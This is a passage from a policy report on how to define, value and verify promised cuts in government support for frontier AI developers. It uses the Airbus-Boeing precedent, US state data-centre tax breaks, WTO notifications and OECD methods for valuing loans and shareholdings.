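Even with such a list, the parties disagreed about support that wasn't for any particular aircraft. Germany had protected Airbus's German partner against exchange-rate losses. The EU considered such guarantees outside the ban on production support because they weren't tied to a specific aircraft, but the United States disagreed. A cheap electricity tariff for all of a developer's data centres would raise the same problem because it isn't tied to a particular model. The commitment should therefore cover general support for a frontier developer as well as support for named projects.

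### Baseline, prices and timing

In a fast-growing industry, the choice of baseline years can matter more than the size of the promised cut. If support was $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion in three successive years, a 20% cut from the latest year would leave $3.2 billion. The same cut from the three-year average would leave less than $1.9 billion, 53% below the latest year. An average also makes it harder for a government to inflate the baseline by bringing forward a few large grants, particularly if the years chosen were over before negotiations started.

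A baseline also has to record the terms of existing measures. The aircraft agreement exempted support that governments had already committed, provided they didn't make the terms more generous. One day before the signing, the EU gave the United States a list of its existing commitments that left out key terms of the loans. GAO concluded that the United States had no baseline for detecting a change. Airbus's German partner had already suspended its repayments to the German government, and American officials could not determine whether its loan terms allowed this.

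An exemption for existing measures could also leave most support untouched. The OECD (2026) studied industrial policy in 20 countries between 2019 and 2023 and found that most measures had begun before 2019 and that they tend to last a long time. Support for AI is newer, so the share of older measures might be smaller, but a tax exemption with no end date could outlast any commitment.

Inflation can account for part of a cut without any decision by the government. If prices rise by 3% a year, a budget frozen for five years loses about 14% of its purchasing power. The same budget may still buy more compute each year, because chips improve. If a dollar bought 30% more computing each year (an invented rate), a government could cut its support by 20% and still pay for 4% more computing than the year before. A commitment in constant prices is the simplest to check, but someone worried about the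 speed of frontier training would also want to know how much compute the remaining support buys.

Some negotiators may prefer to cap support as a share of something else, as the aircraft agreement did, but this gives the parties a second figure to dispute. The US House of Representatives' Subcommittee on Aviation reported in 2005 that governments were providing nearly $4 billion towards the A380, or 27% to 33% of its expected development cost of $12 billion to $15 billion. USTR counted $3.2 billion in loans to launch the A380, but about $6.5 billion in total once it included other loans and infrastructure. Dividing the lowest support figure by the highest cost gives a share of 21%, well within the agreement's limit, while dividing the highest support figure by the lowest cost gives 54%, far above it. A cap based on turnover is also a poor fit for AI, because a developer whose sales tripled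 could receive three times the support.

Finally, a government may announce support, legally commit to it and pay it years apart. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* warns that published figures for AI mix actual spending with soft commitments, budget allocations and multi-year political plans. A verifier cannot tell whether support has fallen by comparing last year's payments with this year's announcements.

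Payments are the easiest to confirm afterwards, but they come late. In 2005 European governments offered to postpone paying their loans for the A350. USTR (2005) objected that the promise to back the aircraft would affect Airbus's financing costs regardless of when the governments paid. By that reasoning even an announcement is worth something, but a government can quietly drop a plan it has only announced, and the value of such a plan is guesswork. Legal commitments are the better basis because they come early enough to give warning and a verifier can later compare them with the payments.

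### Subsidy value

Subsidy value, also called grant equivalent, puts grants, tax exemptions and loans on a common scale. A grant counts in full. A tax exemption usually counts as the tax the company would otherwise have paid, and a loan counts only as the interest saved.

In the following invented example, a government abolishes its grants for frontier AI but expands its tax exemptions and loans. It lends at two percentage points below the market rate in both years, so each billion of loans outstanding saves the borrowers 0.02 billion a year.

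| Measure (billions of dollars) | Year 0, face value | Year 0, subsidy value | Year 1, face value | Year 1, subsidy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax exemptions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| State loans outstanding | 10.0 | 0.2 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 13.5 | 3.7 | 32.4 | 3.0 |

The government's claim that it has cut grants by 100% and a rival's complaint that the face value of all the measures has risen by 140% would both be true. Subsidy value, which has fallen by 19%, is the best of the three figures for judging how much the companies gain. Face value is misleading because it treats a dollar that the company must repay as equal to a dollar it can keep. The OECD's study of 20 countries avoids adding the two together by reporting grants and tax expenditures, at 1.55% of GDP in 2023, separately from financial instruments such as loans, at 0.92%.

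The 19% fall depends on the two-point gap, however, and the market rate behind that gap is an estimate, because no bank has lent to the company on this scale. If the true gap were 5.5 points, the support would have been worth 4.05 billion in both years, and with any larger gap the support would have risen. A gap that large is quite possible for a young developer with heavy losses. The parties should therefore agree in advance how to set the market rate, because afterwards each will have a reason to prefer a different rate.

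The timing rule can also reverse the result. The table counts one year's saving on all outstanding loans. Suppose the parties instead count the whole value of each loan in the year the government commits to it. Suppose also that the new loans run for ten years with repayment at the end, and that the original 10 billion dates from before Year 0. Year 0 support then consists only of grants and exemptions, worth 3.5 billion. In Year 1, the new loans of 20 billion save the borrowers 0.4 billion a year for ten years, or 4 billion before discounting for the delay. Adding the exemptions brings Year 1 support to 6.4 billion, 83% more than in Year 0. Both methods are valid, but the annual figure measures the help companies are getting now, while the commitment figure measures the help the government has just promised them. If the annual figure falls while the commitment figure rises sharply, support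 may have moved into loans.

The aircraft agreement did not use subsidy value in this sense. Its minimum interest rates were based on governments' borrowing costs, which are normally lower than a manufacturer's, so a loan could meet the terms and still contain a subsidy. Airbus and the EU argued that government loans for 30% of the A380's cost would be within the 33% limit. The US government replied that the loans also had to meet the WTO's rules, which FlightGlobal described as tougher than the agreement's.

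### Data centres that do several jobs

The hardest distinction to make is between frontier training and everything else. A single data centre may train a frontier model, run finished models for customers and host ordinary cloud work, such as a retailer's website. If the state gives the data centre cheap land and power, it is unclear how much of that counts as support for frontier AI.

There are three practical ways to answer, and they can give very different results. Suppose a data centre receives support worth $100 million a year. In Year 0 a developer uses 40% of the computing for frontier training and 35% to serve its own customers, and unrelated companies rent the other 25%. In Year 1 the government changes nothing, but the developer moves all its training to an unsubsidised site and uses the freed machines for customer workloads it previously ran at that site.

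| Method | Counted in Year 0 | Counted in Year 1 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By compute use: the share spent on frontier training | $40 million | 0 | Records of what the chips were doing |
| By recipient: the share that frontier developers use for any purpose | $75 million | $75 million | Rental contracts and ownership |
| By facility: everything, if the site is large enough for frontier training | $100 million | $100 million | The site's size and the support it receives |

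Allocation by compute use can make support appear to have fallen to zero when it has not fallen at all, although the method looks the most accurate. The developer still saves as much money as before and can spend it on training elsewhere. The method also requires a clear distinction between training and inference, which developers are blurring. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model produces large numbers of answers and the developer adjusts it according to their quality. Most of that work is inference, although its purpose is training. A verifier would need detailed records from inside the data centre and would have to trust the operator's labelling of work as training or inference, much as the EU had to trust Boeing's account of its own benefits.

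Allocating support by recipient handles the swap between sites, because the count doesn't depend on what the developer does with the machines. But it misses support given to a landlord, power company or cloud provider that passes the benefit on to the developer through lower prices. It would also miss support for a new company that hasn't yet trained a frontier model. And it counts support that might never go toward a frontier model, such as a public grant to a developer for medical research.

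Allocation by facility is the easiest to check from outside, because the verifier doesn't need to know what work is done inside. But it misses support that isn't tied to a building, such as grants for researchers, and developers could split a training run among several sites that each fall below the threshold. It also counts everything at a facility as frontier AI, even a retailer's website hosted there, which would be clearly unfair for a public supercomputer that mostly serves climate scientists.

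The OECD uses a fourth approach for national statistics, multiplying a broad category of spending by a fixed proxy for AI's share. For computer hardware, the proxy is the percentage of a country's information-technology patents that concern AI. Using this and similar calculations, the OECD estimates that the EU's public sectors invested €69 billion in AI in 2023. The approach is reasonable for comparing economies, but it can't verify a cut. If a government stopped all support for AI data centres while its inventors filed more AI patents, the estimate could rise. The estimate also doesn't distinguish frontier training from other uses of AI.

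The best compromise is to count all of a facility's state support unless the operator proves that some of the work there was not for frontier developers. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, which holds the records. Operators of public supercomputers could easily produce their user lists, and a commercial operator that preferred secrecy would have all its support counted. Support that isn't tied to a facility would still have to be counted by recipient.

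### A model commitment

In the following commitment by an imaginary State A, the dates, percentages and thresholds are only illustrations.

| Wording | Reason |
|---|---|
| In 2028, 2029 and 2030, State A's support for frontier AI will be worth at least 20%, 35% and 50% less than its yearly average for 2023–2025, in 2025 prices. | A falling schedule prevents the problem of the aircraft agreement, where a fixed ceiling allowed support to continue. State A can no longer inflate the baseline years, and inflation can't do the cutting. |
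| Support counts if it comes from any public body, including regions, state-owned banks, funds and utilities, and the armed forces. | Otherwise State A could move a grant from a ministry to a bank. |
| All support counts if it goes to a company that has trained a model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. State capital for the company's suppliers counts in proportion to their sales to it. | A relative threshold keeps up with the technology. The rule on suppliers covers cases like Aérospatiale's. |
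| All support for a data centre above 100 megawatts counts, unless the operator proves that frontier developers used only part of it. | Outsiders can check the size of a site, and only the operator can show who used it. |
| Each measure counts at its subsidy value. An annex fixes the method for setting market interest rates. | Face value exaggerates loans, and a disputed interest rate could turn a fall into a rise. |
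| Grants, loans, guarantees and equity count in full when a public body commits to them. Tax exemptions count when a company uses them. | Commitments give early warning. Nobody knows the cost of a tax exemption until companies claim it. |
| Before 2028 State A will hand over a list of existing measures with their full terms. Any more generous terms count as new support. | The United States lacked this information about Airbus's old loans. |
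| If the parties disagree for 90 days about how to count a measure, a panel named in the annex will decide. | The aircraft agreement offered only consultations, and the argument over indirect support lasted until it ended. |

State A would also need a rule for emergencies. The aircraft agreement let a party temporarily suspend some of its limits if a manufacturer's survival was in danger, as long as it informed the other side immediately and disclosed the measures. For AI, State A could keep the right to rescue a developer but count the rescue toward its total support. It would then have to make deeper cuts elsewhere or admit that it had missed the target.

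Priority permits and other favours that involve no payment are hard to include in a total, because any value assigned to them would be arbitrary. State A could instead promise not to give frontier developers permits or grid connections ahead of other applicants, and to publish any exceptions. A verifier would then check what officials did, without having to decide what a faster permit was worth.

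## Reading what governments disclose

To check whether State A has kept its promise, a verifier can begin with the records State A already publishes. Governments produce these records for legislators and taxpayers rather than for rivals, and the records cover financial support far better than other kinds of help. But they take little effort to read, and a false claim is harder to sustain if it has to match several of them.

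### Budgets and final accounts

A budget sets out what a government plans to spend, and the out-turn records what it did spend. Support can fall below the budgeted amount without any announcement if a ministry leaves part of a grant programme unspent, and it can rise above that amount if a legislature adds money mid-year to a programme it had publicly cut. Out-turns usually appear some months after the financial year ends, and audited accounts come later.

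Few budgets have a line for frontier AI, so a verifier has to follow named programmes and look for replacements when one disappears. Suppose a €300 million line for AI computers disappears from the science budget while the energy ministry's line for "digital infrastructure" grows by €290 million. This would be worth investigating, though it wouldn't prove that the spending had moved.

The US federal budget counts a loan at its expected lifetime cost to the government, which officials calculate using the Treasury's own borrowing rates. As with the minimum rates in the aircraft agreement, a loan to a young AI developer could therefore appear in the budget as costing nothing and still be worth a great deal to the developer.

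### Tax-expenditure reports

A tax exemption doesn't show up as spending, because no money leaves the treasury. Many governments estimate the lost revenue in a tax-expenditure report, usually every year or two, but the estimates can be poor. Georgia raised its estimate of what data-centre exemptions would cost in fiscal 2026 by 664%, to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed's summary of a report by Good Jobs First, a watchdog that tracks company subsidies. The earlier estimate must have been about $330 million.

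If Georgia then lost only $2 billion, its officials could compare the result with the forecast and announce a 20% cut without having changed anything.

Hardy (2026), in *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says*, lists 14 American states, including Indiana, North Carolina and Utah, that Good Jobs First found did not disclose the revenue they lose to data-centre tax breaks. States name the companies that benefit even less often. Forward Kentucky's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* reports that 11 of at least 36 states with such incentives do so.

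South Carolina used to include data-centre tax breaks in its tax-expenditure report but no longer discloses their cost anywhere, according to WRHI (2026), a local radio station. Someone comparing an old report with a new one could easily mistake the missing line for a repeal. Checking the tax code avoids this mistake, because companies can still claim the exemption if it is still law.

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, publishes much more. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) values the state's exemption at $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. But the companies supplied the figures, and no official validated them. The law allows the department to publish only totals, so outsiders can't tell how much any one company saved or how much of the equipment was for frontier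 training. The totals also leave out any city and county incentives, because the department did not have that information readily available.

An outsider can still do a rough check. The companies reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in fiscal 2025, so their tax saving was 5.9% of what they bought. Virginia's sales tax is 5.3%, and somewhat higher in the north of the state, where many of the data centres are, so the totals for purchases and tax savings are consistent. But both totals come from the same companies, and the check would miss a building that a company left out of its return, because the omission would lower both.

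The report is also slow to appear. It came out in January 2026, six months after fiscal 2025 ended and eighteen months after fiscal 2024 ended.

### Award and purchasing databases

A verifier can often find individual grants, loans and contracts. The US government's USAspending website lists federal awards with the recipients' names. Most appear within weeks, although the Defense Department's contracts take about three months longer and classified contracts don't appear.

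A contract's headline value can be much larger than the amount the government has committed. In June 2025 the Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million but committed only about $2 million at the start. A verifier should count the committed amount, as in State A's promise, and treat the ceiling as a warning of what might follow. The database also can't show whether the government overpaid, because that depends on what other suppliers would have charged.

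The European Union's register of state aid awards is closer to what a verifier needs. Member states generally must publish each award above €100,000, including awards by regions and cities. Each entry gives the recipient, the public body that granted the aid, the date, the form of the aid and usually its subsidy value. Governments have six months to publish most awards and a year to publish tax aid, whose amount they may give as a range.

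The register covers only what EU law regards as state aid. It leaves out loans that a government believes to be on market terms and tax breaks open to every business. Money managed by the EU's own institutions doesn't count as state aid either, so the register could omit the EU's share of the planned AI gigafactories but include a national government's contribution to the same facility. The European Investment Bank's loan to Airbus would normally be missing for the same reason. A verifier of a European claim therefore also has to check the EU's own spending records.

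### Auditors' reports

Public auditors can often see records that companies and ministries keep from everyone else, and they have less reason than a ministry to make a programme look good. But they choose what to audit, and they may not return to the same subject for several years.

Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reports that Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), put the cost of the state's data-centre tax exemption at $1 billion in fiscal 2024, compared with the Department of Taxation's $1.29 billion. The figures differ probably because JLARC counted only state taxes, while the department included local ones. Both are defensible, but a government that switched from the higher figure to the lower would appear to have cut its support by more than a fifth.

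A verifier can count a tax break as support even if a government argues that it pays for itself, because the company saves the same amount whether or not the state later gets the money back. The Virginia Department of Taxation, for example, estimated that data centres would bring in $1.70 of state and local tax over five years for every dollar of exemption. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reported that the auditors' latest review found a return of 22 cents, but that figure leaves out local revenue, which is most of what data centres pay.

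The auditors' latest review also suggests that withdrawing the exemption would slow the building of data centres in Virginia less than earlier reviews implied. According to Heckt, in *JLARC*, the earlier reviews assumed that 90% to 100% of the industry's activity in the state depended on the exemption, while the new one assumes about 50%. The auditors expect the exemption to matter even less in future as power supply and local opposition weigh more heavily in companies' decisions. The 50% is an estimate of what Virginia would lose, and the effect on the national total would be smaller because some of those data centres would go to another state.

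### Notifications to the WTO

Every member of the World Trade Organization is supposed to submit a subsidy notification by the end of June each year. It should give each subsidy's form, amount, purpose and duration, along with figures that let other members judge the effect on trade. A member with nothing to report is meant to file a "nil" notification, according to GIGA, a German research institute. A member that files nothing has therefore failed to report, even if it has no subsidies.

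Most WTO members fail to submit their subsidy notifications on time. The OECD counts 26 members that made no notification for 1995, or 23% of the membership, and 117 for 2025, or 70%. The 2025 figure comes from a WTO note dated 3 October 2025, only three months after the deadline, and many governments file late. By the end of April 2026, 100 notifications were still missing, from about 60% of members, according to ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). Governments may also have filled some of the gaps for 1995 in the decades since, which would exaggerate the decline in reporting. Even so, a verifier can't count on finding a notification.

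The notifications that do arrive may be incomplete. The OECD says that WTO members disagree about what counts as a subsidy, and that some have left out support from regional and local governments. The agreement also covers only trade in goods. Because access to an AI model is a service, a government could argue that it has no duty to notify a grant to a developer. It would have a weaker argument for leaving out support for a chip factory, since chips are goods.

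Under Article 25 of the WTO's subsidies agreement, any member can ask another in writing about a subsidy, or ask why it did not notify a particular measure. The other government must answer as quickly as possible, but the agreement sets no deadline. The United States once proposed a limit of 60 days for a first answer and 30 days for follow-up questions, with unanswered requests staying on the committee's agenda. *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist*, from the Canadian research institute IISD, reported at the time that it was unclear whether the proposal would go any further.

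If a government still doesn't notify a subsidy after another member raises it, that member can report the subsidy to the committee. The United States did this in 2011, when it listed nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones. Such a list helps other verifiers because it replaces a general complaint about secrecy with named measures that the accused government has to explain or ignore in public.

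The notification requirement is weak because a government that ignores it faces little more than questions and some embarrassment, whereas one that notifies fully may give its rivals evidence for a trade case. Under the agreement, notifying a measure does not prejudge whether it is legal, but that does little to reassure a government that expects a dispute. Notifications are therefore most useful to a verifier when a government discloses support in them. A missing notification is very weak evidence that support has ended.

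### What American states cut in 2026

The tax breaks that American states give data centres are an unusually good test of these records, because legislators or governors in more than ten states turned against the breaks within months. Politicians described quite different steps as ending the subsidy. A pause stops officials from approving new awards but leaves the law in place, so a later governor can resume approvals, whereas a repeal removes the law itself. In either case, companies with existing contracts may continue to benefit.

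Ohio had forecast that its sales-tax exemption for data centers would cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, according to Seattle DJC's *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers as tech firms face pressure* (2026), but it cost $554 million in 2024 and nearly $1.6 billion in 2025. Stein (2026), in *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break*, puts the 2025 total at about $2 billion with local taxes included. Stein wrote for Policy Matters Ohio, which wants the state to tax the equipment. Signal Ohio, a local news outlet, reported the scale of the exemption, and Governor Mike DeWine paused new applications in May 2026.

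The pause did not affect the largest recipients. WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026) reports that contracts journalists obtained from the state's Department of Development exempt any facility that Amazon, Meta or Google builds in Ohio until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively. These companies can keep adding exempt data centres during the pause, so Ohio's support could continue to rise without any new awards.

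A summary of the law would not have revealed this. WOWO's *Ohio lawmakers take another run at ending lucrative data center tax breaks* says that the exemption can last up to 15 years. A verifier relying on that figure would expect the oldest awards, from before 2019, to expire by the early 2030s, more than 20 years before the date in Amazon's contract.

By late November 2026 Ohio had not repealed anything. Senate Bill 374 would end new awards from October 2027 but leave existing agreements in place. The bill had its first hearing in mid-November, with only weeks left in the session. One of its sponsors, Kent Smith, also wants to recover money from companies that have already benefited. Some legislators in the lower house want to renegotiate the existing agreements. Of these proposals, only renegotiation would reduce what the state already gives up each year.

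New Jersey went further, but withdrew only money it had not yet promised to anyone. The New Jersey Legislature's *S3432* (2024) created a $500 million programme of tax credits for AI investment. Half went to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. The other half was still uncommitted in the summer of 2026, when the legislature voted to withdraw it. Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the act on 27 August (Tittel, 2026, *Governor Sherrill’s data center bills aren’t guardrails. They’re green lights*).

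CoreWeave keeps its award, which the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (2026) reports is worth $50 million a year for five years, on condition that the company stays in New Jersey for at least ten. Its data centre is due to open in early 2027. If the credits begin only then, the programme's yearly support for AI data centres will rise from nothing to $50 million after the state has ended the programme.

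News reports conflict on what happened to the uncommitted $250 million. As introduced, the New Jersey Legislature's *End Data Center Tax Credits Act* (2026) would have created tax credits for energy storage and for some households. The NJ State House News Service reported that legislators dropped that plan and cancelled the money. But Seewald (2026), in *Legislature votes to eliminate $250 million in AI data center tax credits*, says both that the bill eliminated the credits and that it redirected them to other economic development. The difference matters to a verifier because redirected money might return to a data centre under another name. The enacted text is a better guide than the news, and later budgets are better still. Later budgets will also show what comes of Sherrill's new innovation proposal, which Tittel (2026), in *The billionaire bargain behind New Jersey's AI push*, attacks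 for its plans for supercomputers and very large data centres.

Virginia kept its exemption. The state Senate wanted to end it in 2027, eight years early, but in June the two chambers agreed to tax data centres' electricity instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026), operators will pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year.

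Virginia could present this as a reduction with some justification, since the tax would take back almost a third of the exemption's fiscal 2025 value if it raises the full $600 million. But the exemption grew by about $650 million between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, which is more than the tax can raise in any year. If purchases keep growing at that pace, a single year's growth will cancel out the tax. A verifier should report the exemption and the tax separately so that readers can see both changes. Legislators didn't settle the exemption's future at a joint meeting in October, according to WVTF's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (2026), and some have promised to return to it in the session that starts in January 2027.

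A government can withdraw support from existing sites, as Washington State has done. *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* (Plautz, 2026) reports that data centres there have had to pay sales tax when they replace or refurbish old servers since 1 July 2026. Operators replace servers every few years, so the change should reach every existing site fairly soon. It will be easy to check, because companies need a certificate to claim the sales tax exemption. In a review of the exemption for the state's three most urban counties, the legislature's auditors counted four certificates for data-centre owners and six for tenants, with an estimated saving of $42.4 million over 2023–26 (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026, *2026 tax preference review*).

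| State | New awards | Existing benefits | What would show that support had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Paused since May 2026, but the law remains | Continue, in some cases until at least 2055 | Expired or amended contracts, and a yearly cost of zero |
| New Jersey | The uncommitted $250 million is cancelled | CoreWeave's $250 million award continues | A record of the last credit issued to CoreWeave, and no successor programme in the budget |
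| Virginia | Continue; the exemption is due to expire in 2035 | Continue, with a new tax on electricity | A Department of Taxation report with no exempt purchases |
| Washington | No exemption for replacement servers since July 2026 | Lost as operators replace their servers | No valid exemption certificates for replacement equipment |

No state is paying these companies directly, so none of the documents in the last column records payments. Some of the documents will also take years to appear. If Virginia repealed its exemption effective July 2027, the first full year without it would be fiscal 2028, and on the present two-year schedule the department would not report on that year until January 2030. Legislators could ask for the figures sooner, but a foreign government would have to wait or find other evidence.

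Companies can also replace a lost exemption with other support. Ian Boccaccio of Ryan, a tax firm, told the Wall Street Journal that he was urging data-centre clients to consider other investment tax breaks that states offer. The newspaper also named Indiana, West Virginia and Wyoming as states where future projects might go for better terms. Indiana is one of the 14 states that do not publish how much revenue they lose, so if data centres move there from Ohio, the total that American states report could fall even though the companies save as much tax as before.

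## Estimating support from company accounts

When a government leaves support out of its records, the company that received it may still have to report it in its accounts. The OECD gives the example of a company that gets $150 million in grants or tax incentives in one year. Its results will look better than its sales and costs can explain, investors will want to know why, and an audited company that conceals the support can face legal penalties. The accounts also combine support from ministries, cities and state banks, which a verifier would otherwise have to look for in many places.

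Some kinds of support are much easier to find in the accounts than others. Most of the following table applies an analysis from the OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* to an AI developer.

| Support | Effect on the developer's accounts | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Lower research costs | Yes, if the notes list it separately |
| Grant towards a data centre | Lower depreciation for as long as the company uses the building | Often, but spread over many years |
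| Loan below the market rate | Lower interest costs | Not directly, but an outsider can estimate it |
| Income-tax credit | Lower tax | Usually, in the note on tax |
| Sales-tax exemption for servers | Lower purchase cost | Rarely |
| Cheap electricity | Lower running costs | Rarely |
| State purchase of shares | More cash, and perhaps years of low profits | Yes, if the company discloses the buyer and the price |

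Company accounts usually leave out sales-tax exemptions, a serious gap when estimating support for American data centres. A company that buys $1 billion of servers without paying a 6% sales tax records a cost of $1 billion and normally does not report the $60 million it saved. Company accounts would therefore miss most of the exemption that Virginia valued at $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. Government records, despite their faults, are the better source for this kind of support.

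Income statements spread a grant towards a building over the building's accounting life. Suppose a government gives $500 million towards a data centre that the company writes off over ten years. The grant lowers the company's costs by $50 million a year, including in years after the government has stopped paying. A verifier needs the notes or the cash-flow statement to find out when the money arrived.

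### The OECD's MAGIC database

The OECD has applied this approach to 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups, covering 15 sectors and the years 2005 to 2024. Its database is called MAGIC (Manufacturing Groups and Industrial Corporations). The OECD says its researchers collect the figures by hand from annual reports and from the prospectuses that companies publish when they issue shares or bonds, and sometimes check them against government databases.

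MAGIC covers grants, income-tax concessions and below-market borrowing. For grants, the researchers mostly use the amounts that companies report. For tax, they estimate how much a company saved through special provisions, which requires some judgement. If the normal rate is 25% and a company pays 15% on a profit of $1 billion, it has apparently saved $100 million. But companies can normally set past losses against later profits, and the OECD doesn't count that as support. An AI developer that becomes profitable after years of losses could therefore pay very little tax without receiving any state support.

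Subsidies to the companies in MAGIC came to $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of their revenue. That was the highest share since 2009, when falling sales inflated the share. Between 2005 and 2024, companies based in China received three to eight times as much support relative to revenue as companies based in OECD countries, depending on the region. For Chinese chipmakers, support reached nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022.

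Measuring support as a share of revenue can give a misleading picture of whether it has fallen. In 2024 semiconductor companies received more in subsidies than the year before, but their sales grew by 30%, so subsidies fell slightly as a percentage of revenue. A verifier should therefore use the amount of support, as State A's commitment does. Comparing a subsidy with revenue can also make it look unimportant. The OECD's *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025), which used an earlier version of the database, put the median subsidy at 0.7% of revenue but nearly 9% of investment in buildings and equipment. The comparison with investment is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to build a data centre.

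The same study found that fewer than 3% of the companies received no support over the whole period, and about half received some every year. The form of the support often changed over time. If AI developers resemble these manufacturers, it would be unusual for a large one to stop receiving support altogether, and a verifier presented with such a claim should check whether the support has continued in another form.

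A verifier can't settle a claim about frontier AI using MAGIC itself. It includes chipmakers, but it leaves out services unless they come with a manufactured product, so it doesn't cover AI developers. The public version gives totals by year, sector, type of subsidy and group of countries, and the OECD keeps the figures for individual companies confidential. A verifier would have to apply MAGIC's method to the developers' own accounts.

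MAGIC also counts the support a company receives from foreign governments. American chipmakers, for example, have received tax concessions in China and South-East Asia. A fall in support for American companies could therefore result from a policy change by another government, such as Malaysia's. This matters less for Chinese companies, which get nearly all their support at home.

MAGIC doesn't yet count state purchases of shares, although the OECD is working on this. That omission is the largest gap for anyone interested in AI, because technology companies depend more on shares and less on debt than steelworks do. An earlier OECD study did count share purchases and found more than $50 billion of support for 21 semiconductor companies between 2014 and 2018. In that study, support for SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, exceeded 40% of its revenue, and Chinese companies received 86% of the below-market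 equity, according to TechNode (2019). This suggests that a measure without equity could miss much of the support for a young, state-backed AI developer. The 40% isn't directly comparable with MAGIC's figure of nearly 10%, however, which is an average for Chinese chipmakers in later years.

The database also leaves out cheap energy, land and other inputs. The OECD calls its estimates conservative for this reason and because of its assumptions about loans.

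### Valuing a cheap loan

To value below-market borrowing, the OECD compares the interest rate a company actually pays with the rate a private lender would have charged:

Yearly subsidy value = debt × (benchmark rate − actual rate)

Outsiders rarely know the rate on each loan, so the OECD estimates a company's average rate by dividing the interest it paid during the year by its average debt, taken from the balance sheets at the start and end of the year. For example, a company that paid $120 million in interest on an average debt of $4 billion had a rate of 3.0%. If a private lender would have charged 5.5%, the company saved 2.5% of $4 billion, or $100 million, that year.

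The result depends heavily on the benchmark. The following table shows how the result changes if the benchmark is one percentage point higher or lower, and then if less generous government loans raise the company's actual rate to 3.5%.

| Benchmark rate | Value when the company pays 3.0% | Value when it pays 3.5% | Apparent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $60 million | $40 million | 33% |
| 5.5% | $100 million | $80 million | 20% |
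| 6.5% | $140 million | $120 million | 14% |

If State A had promised a 20% cut, it would have met that promise under the first two benchmarks and broken it under the third. But support fell by $20 million in every row. As long as the debt and the benchmark stay the same, a verifier can be more confident about the dollar reduction than about the percentage reduction. A commitment on loans could therefore specify a dollar amount rather than a percentage.

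Using average debt can also produce a false subsidy. Suppose a developer owes $2 billion for most of the year at the market rate of 5.5%, then borrows another $4 billion at the same rate on the last day of December. It has paid $110 million in interest, and the average of its opening and closing debt is $4 billion, so it appears to have paid only 2.75%. The formula would show a subsidy of $110 million that doesn't exist. If the developer had instead borrowed the $4 billion at the start of that year, on 2 January, its apparent rate would have been about 8.25%, high enough to hide a real subsidy. Such errors are likely to be small for a steelmaker with stable debts, but they could be very large for an AI developer that is borrowing quickly. Using quarterly accounts would reduce these errors.

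The average rate also does not identify the lender. If half of a company's loans come from a state bank at 1% and half from private banks at 5%, the accounts might show only the average of 3%.

The benchmark starts with a nearly risk-free base rate, such as the rate at which banks lend to one another. The OECD then adds a margin for the company's credit rating, using the difference between the interest on corporate and government bonds. It adds another margin if lenders expect the government to rescue the company, since they would charge more without that expectation.

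In China the state influences the market rate itself. Between 2010 and 2022, large state-owned commercial banks charged companies on average only 0.2 percentage points more than the official one-year lending rate. If the official rate were 3.5%, a typical borrower would pay 3.7%. Comparing an AI developer paying 3.7% with other local borrowers would reveal no subsidy, because nearly all of them would have received the same favourable terms.

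The OECD still uses an official Chinese rate as its base, but adds a margin that reflects the risk of lending to each company. If that margin were two points, the benchmark in the example would be 5.5%, and a $4 billion debt at 3.7% would contain a yearly subsidy of $72 million. The margin should come from bonds that private investors price freely. Even then, the estimate may be too low if the government is holding down the official rate.

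Any choice of benchmark will be open to dispute. International Tax Review's *The OECD releases final TP guidance on financial transactions* reports that, under the OECD's guidance, a loan within a multinational company is unlikely to have a single market rate and more likely to have a range. Verifiers should publish a range too, and report a fall in support only if support has fallen at every point in that range.

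### Valuing a state shareholding

If a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, a verifier can compare the price the government paid with the market price and count any excess over the market price as a benefit to the company. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. The shares closed that day at $24.80, which gave the government a paper gain of $1.9 billion, according to Fortune (2025). By this test, Intel received no subsidy from the sale, because the government paid less than the market price.

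The government paid for its Intel shares with $5.7 billion of grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid out, and $3.2 billion it had awarded under a defence programme called Secure Enclave. Intel had expected to receive this money without giving up any shares, although it still has to do the defence work. If Intel would otherwise have received all the money, the deal made support less generous. A verifier who counted these awards when the government made them should not count the $8.9 billion again.

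The government also gave up its rights to claw back an earlier grant of $2.2 billion and to share in the profits from it. If there had been a 10% chance of the government recovering the whole grant (an invented figure), cancelling the claw-back would have been worth $220 million to Intel. The market price may also have reflected some hope of government help, in which case it overstates what private investors would have paid for Intel without that help.

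Shares in an unlisted company have no market price. The OECD says the benefit to such a company from a state investment could be anything from zero to the entire investment, depending on whether a private investor would have bought the shares at all. The best evidence that the state invested on market terms is a funding round in which private investors bought the same kind of shares at the same price, with their own money and without a state guarantee. Participation by other state funds proves very little.

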